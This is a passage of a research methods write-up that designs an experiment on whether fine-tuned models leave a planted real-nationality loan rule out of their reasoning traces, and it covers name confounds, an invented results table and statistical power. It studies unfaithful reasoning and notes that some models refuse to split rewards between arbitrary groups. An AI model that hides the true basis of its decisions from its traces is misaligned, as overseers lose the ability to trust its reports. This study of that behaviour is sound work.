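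The researchers also checked whether the group names caused the segregation. If the name "Tufa" suggested medicine, the Tufa would get the medical jobs in every run. Their measure of variation between runs is 0 when a group gets the same mix of jobs every time and 1 when the mixes have nothing in common. Models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so most of the segregation came from chance events within a run. Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent when it answered without reasoning (0.30), which could reflect the names or the fixed order in which the prompt listed the groups.

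An invented nationality isn't completely neutral, however. Daily News Hungary's *Survey* describes a poll that asked about the Piresians, a people the polling firm had made up. Of the respondents who wanted to judge asylum seekers case by case, 60 per cent would have rejected Piresians, compared with 67 per cent for Chinese people and 78 per cent for Arabs. The respondents seem to have applied their attitude to foreigners in general. A model could likewise apply a general norm against judging people by nationality to a nationality it has never encountered. The experiment needs the model to do this, because the norm is part of the invented nationality's social role.

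The sound of a name can carry over too, which is less welcome. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked models to choose between invented city names. The models tended to prefer names that began with a vowel and to avoid longer ones. Names can also suggest a region. In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025), Claude gave invented languages written in Cyrillic names such as Krylovik, which sounds Slavic. Attitudes to Russians could therefore influence a loan rule about "Krylovik" applicants.

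Researchers can reduce these effects by having a program generate a new pair of names for each copy, matched in length and type of first letter. The program should reject existing words, such as tufa, a kind of limestone. Researchers can then ask the untrained model where, for example, a Reku person comes from, and discard any name for which it keeps giving the same region. Using each pair once as codes and once as nationalities prevents any remaining association from favouring one of the two rules.

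The prompt shouldn't give the model a nationality of its own. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), models belonged to arbitrarily named groups and divided ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. The group label alone produced 6 to 9 points of favouritism, though only about 2 when giving points away required a sacrifice. A model playing a loan officer at "the National Bank of Reku" might therefore favour Reku applicants before any training.

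A model can refuse to answer even when the groups are arbitrary. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B refused to divide rewards between two such groups in 10 to 24 per cent of cases when it had no assigned personality, and in less than 5 per cent when it had one. Researchers should count refusals separately for each rule, because more refusals for the invented nationality than for the same word used as a code would be a sign of avoidance.

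### An invented result and how to read it

Suppose a copy counts as naming the attribute if it gives the attribute as a reason in at least a tenth of its traces. The table shows invented results for an experiment with so many copies that chance has no effect.

| Planted rule | Correct choices between the rule and its reverse | Choices based on knowledge | Copies that name the attribute in their traces |
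|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense code | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| Date format | 69% | 38% | 19% |
| Invented nationality | 71% | 42% | 11% |
| Real nationality | 70% | 40% | 2% |

The copies identify all four rules about equally well when asked, but they hardly ever name the real nationality when they reason about an application. This suggests that they avoid mentioning it. The real-nationality copies had learned their rule as well as the other copies had learned theirs, and training had given none of them a reason to write one explanation over another. Unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't explain the omission, since "Mexican" is far more familiar than "Reku". Nationality's weak connection to loan repayment doesn't explain it either, since a reference word has even less to do with repayment.

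The choice questions only require a model to recognise its rule, whereas in a trace it has to bring up the attribute itself. Some rules may be easy to recognise but hard to put into words, and the open questions test for this. If the real-nationality copies also name their attribute in open self-reports as often as the code copies do, they can produce the word, and the case for avoidance is stronger. If they don't, researchers need the other checks for avoidance, such as suppressing the model's tendency to refuse.

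In this example, giving the word a social role lowers the share of copies that name it from 20 to 11 per cent. Replacing the invented nationality with a real one lowers the share further, to 2 per cent. Both the general idea of nationality and something about the particular nationality would then make copies less likely to name the word.

Other results would call for different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
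|---|---|
| Self-reports are accurate for every rule, but traces seldom name any attribute | Models leave out simple reasons of all kinds, so there is no sign of avoidance |
| Traces name the code and the invented nationality equally often, but not the real one | Avoidance depends on particular words or groups, as Arnold and colleagues found in their game |
| Traces name the code, but neither nationality | The social role is enough to cause avoidance |
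| Self-reports and traces are both worse for the real nationality | Either the copies know this rule less well, or they avoid it even when asked directly |
| Self-reports and traces are both worse for the code and the invented nationality | Models have trouble producing unfamiliar words |
| Traces name the real nationality most often | Nationality stands out, or the model considers it a respectable reason |

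The last result isn't far-fetched, since Wang and colleagues' medical models named race more often than age.

### Counting trained models instead of answers

If each rule has 20 copies and each copy writes 200 traces, researchers have 4,000 traces per rule. These are not independent observations, because traces from the same copy all reflect what that copy happened to learn. If a copy has picked up the habit of citing the code, it may do so repeatedly, and its 200 traces then provide little more information than its first few.

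The comparison concerns what training on a rule tends to produce, so each trained copy counts as one observation. For two groups of n copies, with shares p₁ and p₂ that name the attribute, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With p₁ = 0.20 for the code and p₂ = 0.02 for the real nationality, the gap is 18 points:

| What researchers count | Observations per rule | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors |
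|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Copies | 80 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Traces, wrongly treated as independent | 4,000 | 0.7 | 27 |

The last row assumes that each copy names its attribute either always or never. The 20 copies then provide only 20 independent observations, so the gap is not really 27 standard errors.

With 20 copies per rule, the most likely outcome is that about four code copies and no real-nationality copies name their attribute. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives about an 11 per cent chance of a split at least that uneven if the rule made no difference. With 80 copies per rule, the most likely outcome is about 16 against 2, and the chance falls below 0.1 per cent.

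In practice, copies are rarely so consistent. If m is the number of traces per copy and ρ is the correlation between traces from the same copy, the effective number of observations is

n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.3, 20 copies with 200 traces each are equivalent to about 66 independent traces. Doubling the traces per copy adds less than one to this figure, while doubling the copies doubles it. Extra traces still help determine whether a particular copy names its attribute.

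Even copies of a model trained the same way can differ enough to reverse a conclusion. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026), researchers retrained a detector three times with the same data and settings but new random seeds. Their original finding met all the criteria they had set in advance in only one of the three retrained copies.

Other researchers have counted observations in this stricter way. Blumer and colleagues collected up to 100 answers for each pair of names, using different wordings and orders, but counted each pair once in their significance tests. Zhong and colleagues trained 20 Pando models for every combination of task, rule size and type of explanation, drawing a new rule for each model, and averaged their results over models. Plunkett and colleagues planted 100 sets of preferences but trained each model on all of them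 together, so they didn't have 100 separately trained copies.

Four rules with 80 copies each require 320 models, fewer than the 720 in Pando, though Pando's models were small. Eighty copies per rule would still be too few for some comparisons in the invented result. The gap between the code and the invented nationality, 20 against 11 per cent, would be only 1.6 standard errors, and researchers would need about 250 copies per rule for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. They should therefore choose in advance the code and the real nationality as the main comparison, and treat the invented nationality as a guide to the explanation.

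### Remaining weaknesses and their remedies

"Mexican" appears millions of times in models' training data and "Reku" hardly ever, so familiarity and sensitivity still vary together. Researchers can add copies whose reference words are common, such as "window" and "garden", and copies whose real nationality is rare. Wu and colleagues used real but very small peoples, such as the Ket and the Tofa, in another version of their game. If models name "window" as often as "Reku" but avoid naming both rare and common nationalities, word frequency isn't the cause.

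Before training, a model may already treat nationality as more relevant than a code. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026), models wrote programs that make predictions from data about people. Llama 3.3 70B kept 89.1 per cent of the sensitive attributes but only 11.0 per cent of irrelevant ones, such as an ID number or a favourite colour. Researchers should measure how often the model cites each attribute before and after training, and compare the changes.

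Two copies can make the same decisions even though one is much better at reporting its rule. Atkinson and colleagues saw this within a single training run of a model with 32 billion parameters. Late in training, its decision score rose only modestly, to 0.92, while the faithfulness of its self-reports rose sharply, to 0.83. Stopping each copy as soon as it reaches 95 per cent accuracy could therefore leave different rules at different stages of learning. It would be better to keep training every copy past that point and question it at several stages. A gap between the code and the real nationality that appears at only one stage may reflect the timing of learning.

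A result from one base model may not hold for other model families or sizes. In the word-pairing experiment, reasoning reduced Claude's score from 0.59 to 0.18 but left Llama's at 0.46. Size also matters for self-reports. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned the random preferences that Atkinson and colleagues planted, but their self-reports pointed in the wrong direction more often than the right one. A loan experiment with only a small model might find no self-knowledge under any rule, leaving nothing to compare with the traces. Researchers should repeat the experiment in several families, include a larger model, and report the results for each base model separately.

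Using several base models makes it harder to train many copies of each. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) covered five base models with 30 fine-tuned variants, but trained each variant with only one random seed, so it couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. The results were consistent across the base models, which is some evidence that they are robust. For the loan experiment, it would make sense to run all four rules on one base model first, then repeat only the code and real nationality rules on the others, with 80 copies of each.

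A result may depend on how the experiment expresses the attribute. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that an audit with a single cue for race would get the direction of the bias wrong in 32.4 per cent of cases, if the direction found with most cues is treated as correct. Similarly, a finding about "Nationality: Mexican" may not hold for "born in Mexico". Researchers can vary the wording across copies and include several real nationalities, so that the result doesn't depend on how models treat one word.
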